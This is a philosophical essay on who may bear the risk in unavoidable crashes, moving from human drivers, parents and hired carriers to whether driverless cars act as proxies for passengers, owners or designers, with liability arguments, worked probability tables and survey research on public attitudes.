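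So far, the driver and the pedestrian have been equally innocent. Kauppinen thinks that who should bear the risk depends on who is responsible for the danger. In one of his examples, three drunk students race home and jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver, Ricky, can hit them or steer onto a footpath where Sven is walking. Kauppinen argues that Ricky may not steer at Sven, even to save three people, because the students' recklessness created the danger. In another case, three marathon runners follow misleading signs onto a road open to traffic. Kauppinen thinks the driver may steer towards one person to save these three, because they could not have known that they were endangering anyone.

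Kauppinen calls a person *liable* to a harm if she has lost her right against it because of something she did. She need not deserve the harm or be to blame for anything. He says people are liable in an accident if they acted voluntarily, could have known that their act would create a non-negligible risk of such a situation, and could have done something else without unreasonable burden. Other things being equal, anyone who can shift the danger should shift it from people who are not liable to people who are.

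Applied to the bend, this account gives different results depending on how the danger arose.

| How the danger arose | Who is liable | What the driver should do, other things being equal |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was careful and the pedestrian ran out for a dare | Mainly the pedestrian | Brake |
| The driver was speeding and the pedestrian had a green signal | The driver | Swerve |
| The driver was careful and a faulty signal showed the pedestrian green | The driver, to a low degree | Swerve, unless she has a prerogative to brake |

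The speeding driver has a much weaker plea than the careful one. It is still true that swerving might have killed her, but she could have avoided the choice by slowing down. Because she is liable, her life may even count for less than the pedestrian's. In the case of the students, three lives count for less than Sven's, so each counts for less than a third of his. If the speeding driver's life counted for a third of the pedestrian's, she would have to swerve whenever braking gave the pedestrian more than about a 2.7% chance of death, which is a third of 8%. Kauppinen doesn't propose a figure, but he thinks the degree of liability should affect how people share a risk.

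The third row is more controversial. On Kauppinen's account, a careful driver is liable merely because she chose to drive, knowing that cars sometimes go out of control. He excuses a driver who is rushing a heart-attack patient to hospital, since refusing would have been too great a sacrifice, and a nurse with no other way to reach her night shift might claim a similar excuse. Sherry has no such excuse, because she was driving to a new lunch place. Kauppinen accepts that her responsibility is slight, and would prefer Peter to bear part of the burden. But the burden can't be shared on a bend between a ravine and a wall, so a small difference in responsibility puts the whole danger on one person. That is a good reason to let a careful driver keep her prerogative, even if a speeding driver loses it.

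Kauppinen also concludes that a neutral third party who could steer Sherry's car by remote control would have to steer it into the ravine, although Sherry herself might be free not to. The third party's own life is not at risk, so she has no prerogative to set against Sherry's liability. What is permissible may therefore depend on who decides, even when the act, the odds and the outcomes are the same.

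By contrast, the argument from waiving one's claim implies that only Sherry may choose the ravine, because a stranger would have no right to risk Sherry's life. Kauppinen can reply that Sherry has already lost part of her claim by going for a drive. This is plausible if she was speeding, but much less so if she was driving carefully and her car failed. The same doubt arises about a passenger who only ordered a taxi, and about whether a driverless car carrying her has any of the permission she would have had if she were driving.

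## Relationships and duties to particular people

The driver in A may turn into the wall to spare a stranger because she gives up only her own safety. The mother in B would take her child into the wall with her. She also has a *special obligation* to the child, a duty to particular people that arises from a promise, a role or a relationship. *The Possibility of Special Duties* (1986) explains that such a duty binds only one agent. If such duties exist, a mother and a stranger driving the same child and facing the same odds could be required to do different things.

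### Promises, roles and relationships

The simplest source of a special obligation is a promise. Someone who promises to drive a neighbour to hospital has a duty to take her that other drivers do not have.

People attach expectations to roles whether or not those expectations are worth meeting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* gives the example of a concentration camp commandant in Nazi Germany. The regime expected him to kill as many Jews as possible, but this gave him no moral reason to do so. A role therefore creates moral duties only if something else supports it, such as the value of the work or the person's free choice to take it on, both of which support a hired driver's role.

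Parents and children fit neither model well. Few mothers promise their children anything, and a list of what society expects of mothers does not explain why a mother should care. Samuel Scheffler argued in later work that some relationships create duties directly. Valuing a friendship for its own sake partly means seeing it as a source of reasons to act for the friend. People have good reason to value some relationships this way, so they have good reason to see themselves as having special obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. Suppose some neighbours set up a reading group and declare that everyone on the west side of town belongs to it. A resident might have good reason to value her membership, but she does nothing wrong if she stays at home.

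Diane Jeske thinks that the relationship itself creates the duty, whatever its value. In *The Ethics of Partiality*, Lange places Niko Kolodny among those who base the duty on the relationship's value. Both views face the objection that they focus on the relationship instead of the person. A mother who dives into a river after her son is thinking about him, not about their relationship. Kolodny has replied that someone who values a relationship can still focus on the other person. Another answer is that everyone has a reason to save the boy, and the relationship makes his mother's reason stronger. This account suits the bend, where it amounts to giving the child's risk extra weight. It works less well for loyalty, because people have no general duty of loyalty that a friendship could strengthen.

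### Two objections to special obligations

Scheffler (1994), in *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, sets out two objections to duties that come from relationships. One, the *voluntarist objection*, is made on behalf of the person who has the duty. Nobody chooses her parents or brothers, so why should she have to make sacrifices for them that she need not make for others?

Many duties, such as the duty not to kill strangers, apply to people who never agreed to them, so a duty to a particular person isn't unreasonable just because it is unchosen. This is a better reply than treating such duties as contracts that people enter by accepting the benefits of a relationship. The contract account is strained even for friendship, and it fails for a newborn's relation to her brother.

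In any case, the objection has little force against the mother in B. David Archard holds that people who cause a child to exist must make sure someone raises it, which they can do by finding adoptive parents. Elizabeth Brake holds that only people who voluntarily accept parental obligations have them. A mother who bore her child and chose to raise it has duties on both views. She also cannot hand those duties to anyone else while she is on the bend.

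The *distributive objection* is made on behalf of people outside a relationship. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cass owe one another the same, and then Ann and Ben become friends. They gain the rewards of friendship and also a stronger claim to each other's help. Cass has gained nothing, and her claim to their help now ranks below their claims on each other, although she still owes them as much as before. The objection is stronger if Ann and Ben were already richer than Cass.

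Defenders of special obligations reply that friendship and family life are among the greatest human goods, and that nobody could have them without giving some people priority. Scheffler points out that this would show at most that Ann *may* favour Ben, not that she must, as the defenders claim. How far she may favour him also has to depend on the interests of outsiders.

Another reply is that Ann owes Cass no less than she did before and simply owes Ben more. That may be right about time and money, which Ann can take from her own share. But it fails in the case of the bend, where any extra weight the mother gives her child makes the pedestrian less safe. A more promising defence of the practice as a whole is that most pedestrians have somebody who would do the same for them, so most people gain as well as lose from the partiality of others. A person with no family or friends only loses, and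 for her the objection is still a good one. It is a reason to limit how much extra weight a parent may give her child, but not to forbid it altogether.

### What the mother in B owes, and to whom

In B, braking already leads to fewer expected deaths than swerving (0.10 compared with 0.16), so we can't tell from these figures whether the mother's duty to her child adds anything. If a second pedestrian were in the road, with a separate 10% risk of being killed, the expected deaths from braking would rise to 0.20, and swerving would have fewer.

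The mother owes the pedestrians what any driver owes them. Her car is about to hit them, and her having a child doesn't weaken their right not to be killed by her. But she would also harm her child by steering the car into a wall, so her duties to the pedestrians and to her child are both duties not to harm. Scheffler describes a similar conflict, in which the driver of a runaway trolley has to steer towards either his own brother or a stranger. On one common view, he ought to steer towards the stranger.

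In that example the relationship only has to settle an even choice, but with two pedestrians on the bend it has to outweigh a difference in numbers. Suppose the child's risk counts *k* times as much for the mother as a stranger's risk. The child's 8% then weighs 0.08*k*, against 0.20 for the pedestrians. The mother's own 8% adds 0.08 in favour of braking, but only if she wants it to count, because she can waive her own claim to safety.

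| Weight of the child's risk (*k*) | What the mother may do with two pedestrians in the road |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.5 | She must swerve, unless she has a prerogative to give her own life extra weight |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | She may brake, or she may set her own danger aside and swerve |
| More than 2.5 | She must brake, even if she would gladly risk her own life |

Nobody can measure *k*, but the table separates a parent's permission to favour herself from her duty to favour her child, which feel alike when she is frightened. She can choose not to use the permission, but the duty rules out some of her options, and she cannot waive it because she owes it to her child. In the bottom row, a mother who swerved would be brave but would still have wronged her child.

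A parent's own danger excuses less when her child is at risk than when only strangers are. Lange observes that a person might have to risk her life to save her child from drowning but not to save a stranger. Suppose the driver in A is a mother and the pedestrian is her daughter, with the odds unchanged. Many people would let the driver brake if the pedestrian were a stranger, but far fewer would say that a mother may leave her daughter with the larger risk to escape the smaller one herself.

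The child in B needs its mother, which complicates the case. If she dies, the child loses a parent, in addition to any harm it suffers in the crash itself. A parent tempted to sacrifice herself for a stranger may therefore owe it to her child to stay alive, and she is less free to waive her own safety than a driver with no dependants.

Someone who thinks only correctness matters can explain much of this without special obligations. Henry Sidgwick argued in the nineteenth century that people do the most good when each looks after those close to her, partly because she knows what they need. But this justifies partiality only when it has the best results, and it doesn't when there are two pedestrians in the road. Peter Railton suggested that a person may do more good over a lifetime by becoming someone who loves her family, even though love will sometimes lead her to choose a slightly worse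 act. On his view, the mother who brakes acts wrongly but is the kind of person one should try to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says most people are reluctant to see close relationships as a source of blameless wrongdoing. Their reluctance isn't a refutation, but it shows that the two views differ on more than how to describe the mother.

### Risks that parents share with their children

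A father takes his eight-year-old along a mountain ridge, or to school on the back of a motorcycle. If someone objects, he may say that he is taking the same risk.

Between adults, that reply fails if the other person has refused. A young child can neither refuse nor agree in the way an adult can, so the father has to decide for both of them. His willingness to go doesn't show that the ride is worth the risk for the child. The child may only get to school earlier, while the father gets to ride his motorcycle.

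We can test his reply by imagining that he stays at home and someone equally skilled takes the child. If the ridge would then be too dangerous for an eight-year-old, it is also too dangerous with her father there, and if it would be acceptable, he does not need to mention his own risk to justify it. Sharing the danger can even make things worse for her, because if he falls, he cannot help her down.

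The test leaves out how much more a walk with her father may be worth to the child than the same walk with a stranger. Some of the good in family life exists only when people do things together. That can justify a slightly higher risk on the ridge, and perhaps on a motorcycle tour that the child has begged for. But the justification comes from the day's value to the child, which might be just as great if her father were quite safe on an easy path below while she scrambled over the rocks.

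### Hired drivers, captains and guides

The driver in C has no such history with his passenger, but he owes her something because he accepted a fare and because of his job. Under American law, people in that job have traditionally had a stricter duty than other drivers. An ordinary driver must take reasonable care, while Section 2100 of the California Civil Code requires a carrier of persons for reward to use "the utmost care and diligence" to carry them safely and to provide everything necessary for that purpose. The usual rationale is that passengers hand over control of their safety and can do little to protect themselves.

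Not every state keeps this rule. In *Bethel v. New York City Transit Authority* (1998), a case about a bus seat that collapsed under a passenger, New York's highest court replaced it with the ordinary standard of reasonable care. The judges thought that standard was flexible enough to account for the particular dangers of a carrier's work. Even in California, a carrier does not guarantee its passengers' safety.

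The heightened duty applies whether or not the carrier shares the danger. It covers a bus company, which cannot be hurt in a crash, as well as a taxi driver who owns his cab. "Utmost care" requires the driver in C to check his tyres and approach the bend slowly. It does not rank the passenger's life above a pedestrian's, and it is a poor guide to how the driver should weigh one life against another once the pedestrian is in the road.

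A taxi driver's duty to his passenger is less demanding than a mother's duty to her child. Suppose a lorry is about to hit the passenger's side of the car, and the driver can turn so that it hits the driver's side instead. Most people would expect a mother to do that for her child. They would admire a taxi driver who did it, but few would say that the fare entitled his passenger to it.

A ship captain's role does include extra danger. Article 303 of Italy's Navigation Code requires the captain to be the last to leave a ship in danger. When the *Costa Concordia* struck a rock off the island of Giglio in January 2012, its captain, Francesco Schettino, left while passengers were still aboard, and 32 people died. In 2015 a court sentenced him to 16 years in prison for manslaughter, causing a shipwreck and abandoning ship. A captain has to stay in danger because he owes the people aboard protection,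 so Schettino's duty to them did not end when he got himself out of danger.

If a mountain guide and his client are roped together on a steep slope and she slips, she may pull him off with her, so he has as strong a reason as she does to prevent the slip. When they untie on easy ground, his danger no longer depends on her footing, but he still has the same duties to her.

So a decider can share the danger without having a special obligation, and can have a special obligation without sharing the danger.

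| | The decider has a special obligation to the affected party | The decider has none |
|---|---|---|
| The decider shares the danger | A guide roped to a client | A driver who meets a stranger's car on an icy single-track road |
| The decider is safe | A surgeon who operates on a patient | A passer-by who can turn a runaway trolley towards a stranger |

Like the surgeon, the remote driver in F has duties to her passenger if she has accepted responsibility for that passenger. The passengers in C and F would then both have drivers with duties to them, so any difference in the strength of their complaints must have another explanation.

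### Moving the danger onto a stranger

Special obligations plainly affect whom a person should help. The claim that they also affect whom she may harm is much more controversial. Lazar writes in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* that most philosophers, including Jeske, Kolodny and Scheffler, have held that duties to loved ones cannot override serious duties not to harm others.

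Two cases adapted from *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* show why. Maria's sick child will die unless they reach a hospital soon. In the first case, she can save either the child or a man called Wilfred. In the second, Wilfred is stuck on a narrow bridge, and she can get through only by running him over. She is surely permitted to save the child in the first case, and probably required to, but it seems wrong for her to run Wilfred over in the second.

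The distributive objection helps to explain this. It is harder to justify Maria killing Wilfred with her car because of a relationship he has no part in than to justify her not helping him because she loves someone else. Promises have a similar limit. Alistair Macleod argues that only morally permissible acts can create special moral duties. A getaway driver who has agreed to protect a gang of robbers therefore has no duty to them that could count in favour of running down a police officer.

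Lazar rejects the usual view. His argument has a weaker and a stronger version, and the weaker one goes like this:

1. A person may deflect a meteor away from five people, even though it will kill one bystander as a side effect.
2. She may save one person she loves instead of five strangers.
3. So she may deflect a meteor away from someone she loves, even though it will kill one bystander as a side effect.

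If saving five strangers has a weight of 5, the first step implies that the duty not to kill the bystander in this way weighs less than 5, and the second implies that saving the loved one weighs more than 5. Saving the loved one therefore outweighs the duty to the bystander. On Lazar's account, the rescuer still wrongs the bystander she kills, because a duty keeps its force even when a weightier one overrides it.

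McMahan, in *Comment on “Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War”*, doubts that the weights carry over so neatly, since whether an act is permissible can depend on the alternatives. His main objection is about scope, since deflecting a meteor redirects a threat that already exists. He thinks it would be wrong to detonate a bomb that would itself kill the bystander, even if that were the only way to stop the meteor from killing five people or one's own child.

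That distinction separates several things a mother might do on the road. Her choice in B is the easiest to defend. The car is already heading for the pedestrian, and she refuses to turn it towards her child. If her car were sliding towards a wall with the child aboard and she steered it at someone on the pavement, she would be redirecting an existing threat, as in Lazar's third step. If a lorry threatened the child and she mounted the pavement to escape it, her car would be a new threat to anyone walking there. Lazar's argument, even if sound, does not support creating such a threat.

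McMahan nevertheless suggests that a parent might be permitted to kill a bystander as a side effect of saving her child, even if the child would not be permitted to do the same to save himself. A duty to a child could then justify more than the prerogative to protect one's own life does. He thinks this is plausible, if at all, only for the closest relationships, not for neighbours. Presumably it would not extend to a taxi driver and his passenger either. Löschke (2025) goes further in *Agent-Relative Deontological Thresholds*, arguing that in rare cases with very high stakes, an act that would be wrong if done for a stranger can be permissible, or even required, if done for a friend.

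Partiality can also make it harder to justify harming someone close to us without making it easier to justify harming strangers. Scheffler notes that it may be permissible to inflict a small harm on one stranger to spare another stranger a much greater harm, but wrong to inflict the same harm on one's own child for that purpose. This is enough to explain why the mother in B should be reluctant to steer her child into a wall, and it doesn't imply that she may run over someone on the pavement. The evidence for any stronger claim consists mainly of judgements about unusual cases, on which thoughtful people differ.

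### Care and calculation

The discussion so far has treated a relationship as one consideration among others. *Care ethics*, a feminist tradition associated with Nel Noddings, Virginia Held, Eva Kittay and Joan Tronto, starts instead from the fact that everyone depends on other people during parts of their life. In this tradition, acting well means noticing what a particular person needs, taking responsibility for that need, meeting it competently and paying attention to how she responds.

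Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, applies this to self-driving cars. A system that minimises expected deaths can still wrong a passenger who never agreed to be sacrificed, because it leaves nobody who can explain the choice to the people affected, apologise and put things right. Parks also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Its sensors detected her six seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and was designed not to brake hard by itself. In Parks's view, nobody noticed a vulnerable person in need of care.

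That example is better evidence for the importance of attention than for the importance of relationships. The car had a human safety driver, but she was not watching the road. A reliable braking system might have saved the pedestrian without caring about her. The experimental evidence is also unclear. Parks cites research by Chiara Lucifora and colleagues for the claim that people tend to make utilitarian choices in the moment, but later cites the same research for the claim that drivers under time pressure go back to protecting passengers.

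Critics have long worried that care ethics may neglect strangers. In 1984 Noddings wrote that she was not obliged to care for starving children in Africa, because she could not complete that caring without abandoning people she was already obliged to care for. Claudia Card objected in 1990 that such an ethics risks treating our relations with most people as ethically insignificant, since we will never know them individually. Later care ethicists, including Held, have tried to answer the objection by combining care with justice.

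The mother in B has paid attention to her child for years, but she has only about a second to notice the pedestrian on the bend, who is a stranger to her. Her love gives her reasons that a calculating system lacks, but they all favour the child beside her. The pedestrian has to rely on a duty that the mother would owe to anybody.

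## Whose decision a driverless car makes

A driverless taxi has no life to lose and no child to protect, so any permission to favour its passenger over a pedestrian has to come from a person or organisation on whose behalf it chooses. Several people and organisations could fill that role, and they have very different things at stake.

### Five candidates for the decider

The driving system selects the manoeuvre on the bend, but people made the choices that led to it. Engineers decided how the system would weigh one danger against another, a regulator allowed it onto the road, an owner put the car into service, and in D a passenger ordered it.

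| Candidate | What it could lose on the bend | What might justify the car in favouring someone |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Nothing that matters to it | Nothing of its own |
| Passenger (D only) | Her life | Her prerogative to protect herself |
| Owner | A vehicle and its earnings | A weak permission to protect property, and a duty to carry the passenger safely |
| Manufacturer | Money, sales and reputation | Duties of care to passengers and to people outside the car |
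| Regulator | Public trust | A duty to protect passengers and pedestrians equally |

Only the passenger has a life at stake, so a prerogative like the one the driver in A may have could come only from her. Such permissions can sometimes pass from one person to another. For example, someone who may keep her savings instead of giving them to charity may also tell her bank not to donate them, and the bank needs no prerogative of its own to obey her. Similarly, the taxi in D might be permitted to brake because its passenger would have been permitted to brake if she had been driving. The taxi's permission could not extend further than hers, so if she may not mount the pavement to escape a lorry, the taxi may not do it for her.

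But the bank has its customer's instructions, while the taxi's passenger has given only a destination. A company might program its taxis to favour passengers because passengers pay, but it would then be protecting its trade, and a threat to its trade does not give it a prerogative to endanger anyone. It is more plausible that a private car acts for its owner when she chose the settings and is riding in it.

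Special obligations are harder to transfer. Suppose the mother in B sends her child to school alone in a driverless taxi. The taxi company owes the child safe carriage, as the hired driver in C owes his passenger, but the extra weight that the mother may give her child's life does not transfer to the company. Similarly, a babysitter who agrees to look after a child takes on duties to the child but does not become a parent.

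The passenger's part in the journey can also count against her. Kauppinen holds that users of driverless cars are responsible for creating the danger, and so the cars should shift risk from innocent outsiders to their users. On this view, a car that acted for its passenger would have to reflect her liability to bear the risk as well as her prerogative to favour herself.

In E, it does not matter which candidate decides, because none of them may endanger the pedestrian to save an empty car. In D, the answer could depend on whether the car acts for the passenger or for the public.

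### One choice or thousands

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the *moral proxy problem*. A moral proxy is an artificial agent that we regard as choosing on behalf of some person or body. A car might be a proxy for its user, who would otherwise have faced this one choice at the wheel, or for someone who controls many cars at once, such as a designer or regulator.

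Thoma argues that when outcomes are uncertain, a choice that is right once need not be right when repeated a thousand times. Suppose a car's only options are a certain injury of severity 10 and a 9% chance of an injury of severity 100. The gamble has a lower average severity, 9 rather than 10, but a cautious person who faces this choice once may reasonably take the certain injury to rule out the terrible one.

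Now suppose a designer has to settle 10,000 such cases in the same way, and the outcomes are independent. The certain injuries add up to a total harm of 100,000. The gamble produces about 900 severe injuries, for a total harm of about 90,000. It does worse only if it produces more than 1,000 severe injuries, about 3.5 standard deviations above the average.

| Number of independent cases | Total from certain injuries | Average total from gambling | Chance that gambling turns out worse |
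|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 9% |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 23% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 0.03% |

The chance of doing worse rises at first as the number of cases grows, so someone who controls a hundred cases still has a good reason for caution, but a designer who controls many thousands has almost no such reason.

In Thoma's own road case, a driverless car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside while another car comes up fast in the next lane. Staying in lane has a 0.3% chance of killing the person at the roadside, and changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing the two people in the other car. Changing lanes has fewer expected deaths (0.002 compared with 0.003), but Thoma thinks many people would stay in lane to rule out killing two, and that doing so would be neither irrational nor immoral. Over 100,000 such cases,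 staying in lane would kill about 300 people. Changing lanes would kill about 200, with only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

The argument for a whole fleet relies on strong assumptions, including that the probabilities are correct. If the real chance of a severe injury were 11%, gambling in all 10,000 cases would lead to a total severity of about 110,000, and the designer would have made the same mistake in every car. Human drivers misjudge risks too, but not all in the same direction. My example also treats ten injuries of severity 10 as equal to one of severity 100, and someone might think a broken spine is worse than any number of bruises. Thoma's case avoids that problem because it counts only deaths.

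### Which level should govern

Thoma gives two arguments for treating a car as its user's proxy. The first is that reasonable people differ in how cautious they are, so perhaps a liberal state or a technology company should not impose one attitude to risk on everyone. Users could then choose risk settings as well as ethics settings. The second is that it seems unfair to hold a user responsible for a choice that makes sense only across a whole fleet, if she could not control it and would have chosen differently. This argument assumes that users are the right people to hold responsible, which many deny.

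However, designers decide thousands of cases, and to make each car as cautious as its user, they would have to ignore deaths they can foresee. Luck also matters, because two people may use identical cars in identical ways and only one may meet a pedestrian on a bend. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin conclude that all users of such cars should share the responsibility. Thoma points out that holding the company responsible would also remove the luck, and that it would then be natural to judge the choice from the company's position.

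If cars follow their users' caution, more people will almost certainly die. If they follow a designer's calculation of total outcomes across all cars, governments and companies will control choices they used to leave to individuals, and some cars will do things their users would reject even after careful thought. Thoma argues that a car cannot be a proxy for both user and designer when the two call for different choices, so somebody has to choose between them. She doesn't make that choice, but in a shorter piece for the London School of Economics she suggests that the answer may vary with the context.

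Whether a driverless car should follow its user's attitude to risk could depend on who bears the risk. In the lane-changing case, the user is safe whatever the car does, so a cautious setting would express her attitude to other people's deaths. She has no special authority over those, so the car should be set to minimize total harm across the fleet. If the certain injury and the gamble both fall on the user alone, the case for following her preference for caution is much stronger. Total harm across the fleet would still be higher, but nobody would be hurt for the sake of someone else's preference.

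### How cautious to be for someone else

A car that acts for its passenger still needs an attitude to risk. In her survey *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma uses the example of a patient who must choose between losing two years of life for certain and a 10% chance of losing eighteen. The average loss from the gamble is 1.8 years. If a patient may reasonably choose either, what should someone deciding for her choose?

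Some philosophers, including Lara Buchak, think the decider should follow the patient's own attitude to risk where it is known. Buchak adds that a decider who does not know it should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, because nobody could fault a stranger for being too careful within those limits. Luc Bovens thinks a decider may be more cautious than the patient would be, because she may not want a disaster to happen while she is in charge. A third possibility is that one attitude, such as going by the average, is right for everybody. Hecht thinks a decider who does not know the person's attitude may gamble if this gives someone very badly off a chance of a minimally decent life.

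Thoma finds none of the arguments conclusive, and she thinks much depends on what an attitude to risk is. If a cautious person values safety for its own sake, someone who gambles on her behalf deprives her of something she wanted, even if the gamble pays off. If caution is only a way of pursuing her other goals, she loses nothing when the gamble pays off. Thoma compares this kind of caution to a habit of always picking the left-hand lettuce in a supermarket, which a friend doing the shopping need not respect. Caution about death or injury seems more important than that, though a cautious person might still be happy for someone bolder to act for her.

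People do not follow any one of these rules in practice. The survey cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which found little relation between the decisions people made for others and what they predicted those others would choose.

Buchak's rule would make a taxi choose the certain injury for an unknown passenger. If taxis did this in 10,000 cases, the total harm would almost certainly be greater, although each passenger might have preferred it. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into one decision, have proved that such conflicts are hard to avoid. The survey also concentrates on choices for one person. On the bend, the passenger and the pedestrian want opposite things, so respecting both their attitudes to risk does not settle whose safety comes first.

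### The tunnel problem

The philosopher Jason Millar argued in *An ethical dilemma* (Robohub, 2014) that users should often make such choices. In his *tunnel problem*, a driverless version of the case Crisp later used, a car must either hit a child blocking a tunnel or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger.

Millar compares this to a decision at the end of life. Doctors do not decide for a patient whether she will have chemotherapy, or whether anyone should try to restart her heart. Even if they knew more than she did, they would be wrong to do so, because the decision is deeply personal. A designer who decides for every user whether the car hits the wall or the child treats a question without a correct answer as if it had one. Millar calls this paternalism by design. An old woman might always want the car to spare a child, and an animal lover might choose to hit the wall even to spare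 a deer.

He accepts that a car cannot ask about everything. Doctors can sometimes assume consent, and designers could likewise have the car ask only about the most serious choices, especially since too many questions might delay a technology that prevents crashes.

The comparison with a patient who refuses chemotherapy works well for the deer, since the animal lover risks only her own life for something she cares about. It is a poor fit for the child, because the patient's refusal endangers nobody else, and no hospital lets a patient decide that another should die in her place. The child has a claim not to be killed, and the passenger cannot waive it by choosing a setting. Thoma makes a related point about ethics settings in general, that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was hers to make.

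Millar's argument therefore supports a more limited setting than he proposes. A passenger travelling alone could tell her car to accept more danger to herself than the rules require, as the driver in A may do by swerving, but not to put more danger on pedestrians than the rules allow. If a friend were travelling with her, she could not accept the extra danger on the friend's behalf, so the car would need every passenger's agreement before following a setting that put them at greater risk.

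A defender of Millar can reply that if the passenger were driving, she might have a prerogative to protect herself, even at the child's expense. But she would choose the car's setting in advance, at home and in no danger, so she would not have the excuse of fear that a driver braking on the bend can have, and that the cab driver who jumped out of his cab had.

The prerogative is a permission, not an excuse, so she still has it when she is calm. But the rule now requires a much smaller sacrifice from her. Suppose a car reaches a bend like the one in D once in 10 million trips. A setting that makes it swerve adds 8 in a billion to her chance of dying on each trip. Over 25,000 trips, which is 500 a year for fifty years, this comes to about 1 in 5,000, compared with an 8% risk of dying in the next second.

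Someone who sets her car in advance also doesn't know whether she will be the passenger or the pedestrian. If everyone's car swerves to spare pedestrians, each such trip raises the passenger's risk by 8 in a billion and lowers a pedestrian's by 10 in a billion. People who ride and walk about equally often would all be safer. But each of them would be safer still if her own car protected its passenger while everyone else's swerved. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller use this kind of problem to argue for a mandatory setting, since everyone might choose selfishly even though everyone would prefer that nobody did.

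There is some evidence that people choose differently when they program a car in advance than when they drive it. *Autonomous Vehicles Enabled by the Integration of IoT, Edge Intelligence, 5G*, a technical survey, cites a study in which people who programmed a car were more willing to endanger its occupants than people who drove in a simulator. Drivers in a simulator are in no real danger, and the gap might be wider if they were.

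### Doing and allowing harm without a driver

In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard asks how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies when nobody is driving. She begins with Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he reaches a hospital. In one version, a boulder blocks his road, and he can clear it only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car but would then reach the hospital too late. Bob may drive on in the second version, though he may not push the boulder in the first.

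Woollard explains both judgements in terms of what it means for something to belong to a person. Victor's body would not really be his if other people could crush it whenever that was useful, and neither would Bob's body and car be his if he had to make them available to anyone who needed them more. People therefore need protection against being harmed and permission to refuse help, though neither is absolute.

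A pedestrian's body belongs to her whether a human or a machine is steering, so her need for protection is the same. But a driverless car is not quite like a driver, nor quite like lightning, which can harm people without violating anyone's rights. It is disputed whether the car can act for reasons. Woollard thinks the protection can apply even if the car can't. When a driver is too frightened to steer and her car skids into someone, we already say that she did harm, because we treat the car as an extension of her body. Society could adopt a similar convention for driverless cars, by treating some person as doing what the car does or by treating the car itself as an agent.

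Woollard thinks some such protection does apply. A driverless car might be taking a dying passenger to hospital along a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. If it stops, the passenger will die of her injuries, but driving on would crush the pedestrian. Woollard thinks the car clearly must stop, as a human driver would have to. The simplest explanation is that driving on would do harm, while stopping would only allow it.

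The permission to refuse help is different, because it protects the agent, and an empty car has nobody inside to protect. Geoff Keeling describes a motorcyclist who is skidding towards a crowd. A driverless car could brake and let him hit them, or accelerate into him, killing him but saving the crowd. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require the car to intervene. Woollard asks who this would be too demanding for. Killing the motorcyclist may be wrong because of his own rights, but if it is permissible and the car is empty, requiring the car to intervene does not require anyone to let their body be used for others. The programmers have to program some response anyway. An owner might object to the use of her property, but this is a much weaker complaint, and society can make such use a condition of allowing the car on the road.

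If a car with a passenger moves to block a crash, she is not *doing* anything, since the car carries her with it, though making it do so may seem too demanding on her. Woollard concludes that her permission to refuse help becomes a protection against others harming her when they use her car to save people.

This casts doubt on the idea that a passenger's prerogative passes to her car. In A, the driver may be permitted to refuse a sacrifice. In D, on Woollard's account, the passenger has a claim not to be steered into a wall, whether or not the car is her proxy. The pedestrian has the same kind of claim, since braking in lane would do harm to her too. The distinction between doing and allowing harm therefore settles the hospital case but not D, where the taxi would be harming somebody either way. That leaves a 10% risk to one person to be weighed against an 8% risk to another, and being carried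 by the car gives the passenger's risk no extra weight.

### What people said before driverless taxis were common

The best-known surveys on these questions date from the 2010s, when hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless taxi. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff ran six online studies. Participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good, and wanted other people to buy them. For themselves, they preferred cars that would protect their passengers whatever the harm to others. They also opposed laws requiring self-sacrificing cars and said such laws would make them less willing to buy a driverless car. The researchers warned that these laws could lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology.

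Family seems to have mattered a great deal in this apparent selfishness. In their 2015 preprint, Bonnefon and colleagues reported that people were especially reluctant to buy a self-sacrificing car when they thought of relatives riding in it. In one of the studies, people imagined themselves alone, with a colleague or with their family, and *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) reports that those who imagined riding alone still slightly preferred a car that minimised deaths. Some participants may therefore have been thinking less of their own survival than of what they owed their children. The answers do not show that a car should act on such a duty, and participants were only making predictions about a product that nobody could yet buy.

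Other researchers asked whether people apply different standards to humans and machines. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues, 2019) reports two studies in which participants judged both kinds of driver in road dilemmas, seen from different perspectives. Perspective matters here because a pedestrian and a passenger have opposite interests on the bend. According to *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, several studies suggest that people want humans and machines to make similar choices in these dilemmas. This fits the view that only the correctness of the decision matters, but doesn't establish it, because people can want the same choice from two deciders and still think that only one of them was entitled to make it.

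In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked people to assign blame when a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in control and the other could intervene, and each could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame and for causing the death, and the researchers combined the ratings. In one study of 786 Americans, when only one driver made a mistake, people blamed a human (87) and a machine (84) about equally. When both drivers failed to prevent the death, people blamed the machine less if it shared control with a human.

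| Who was in control, and who could intervene | Rating of the driver in control | Rating of the driver who could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Human, then human | 74 | 74 |
| Human, then machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine, then human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine, then machine | 68 | 69 |

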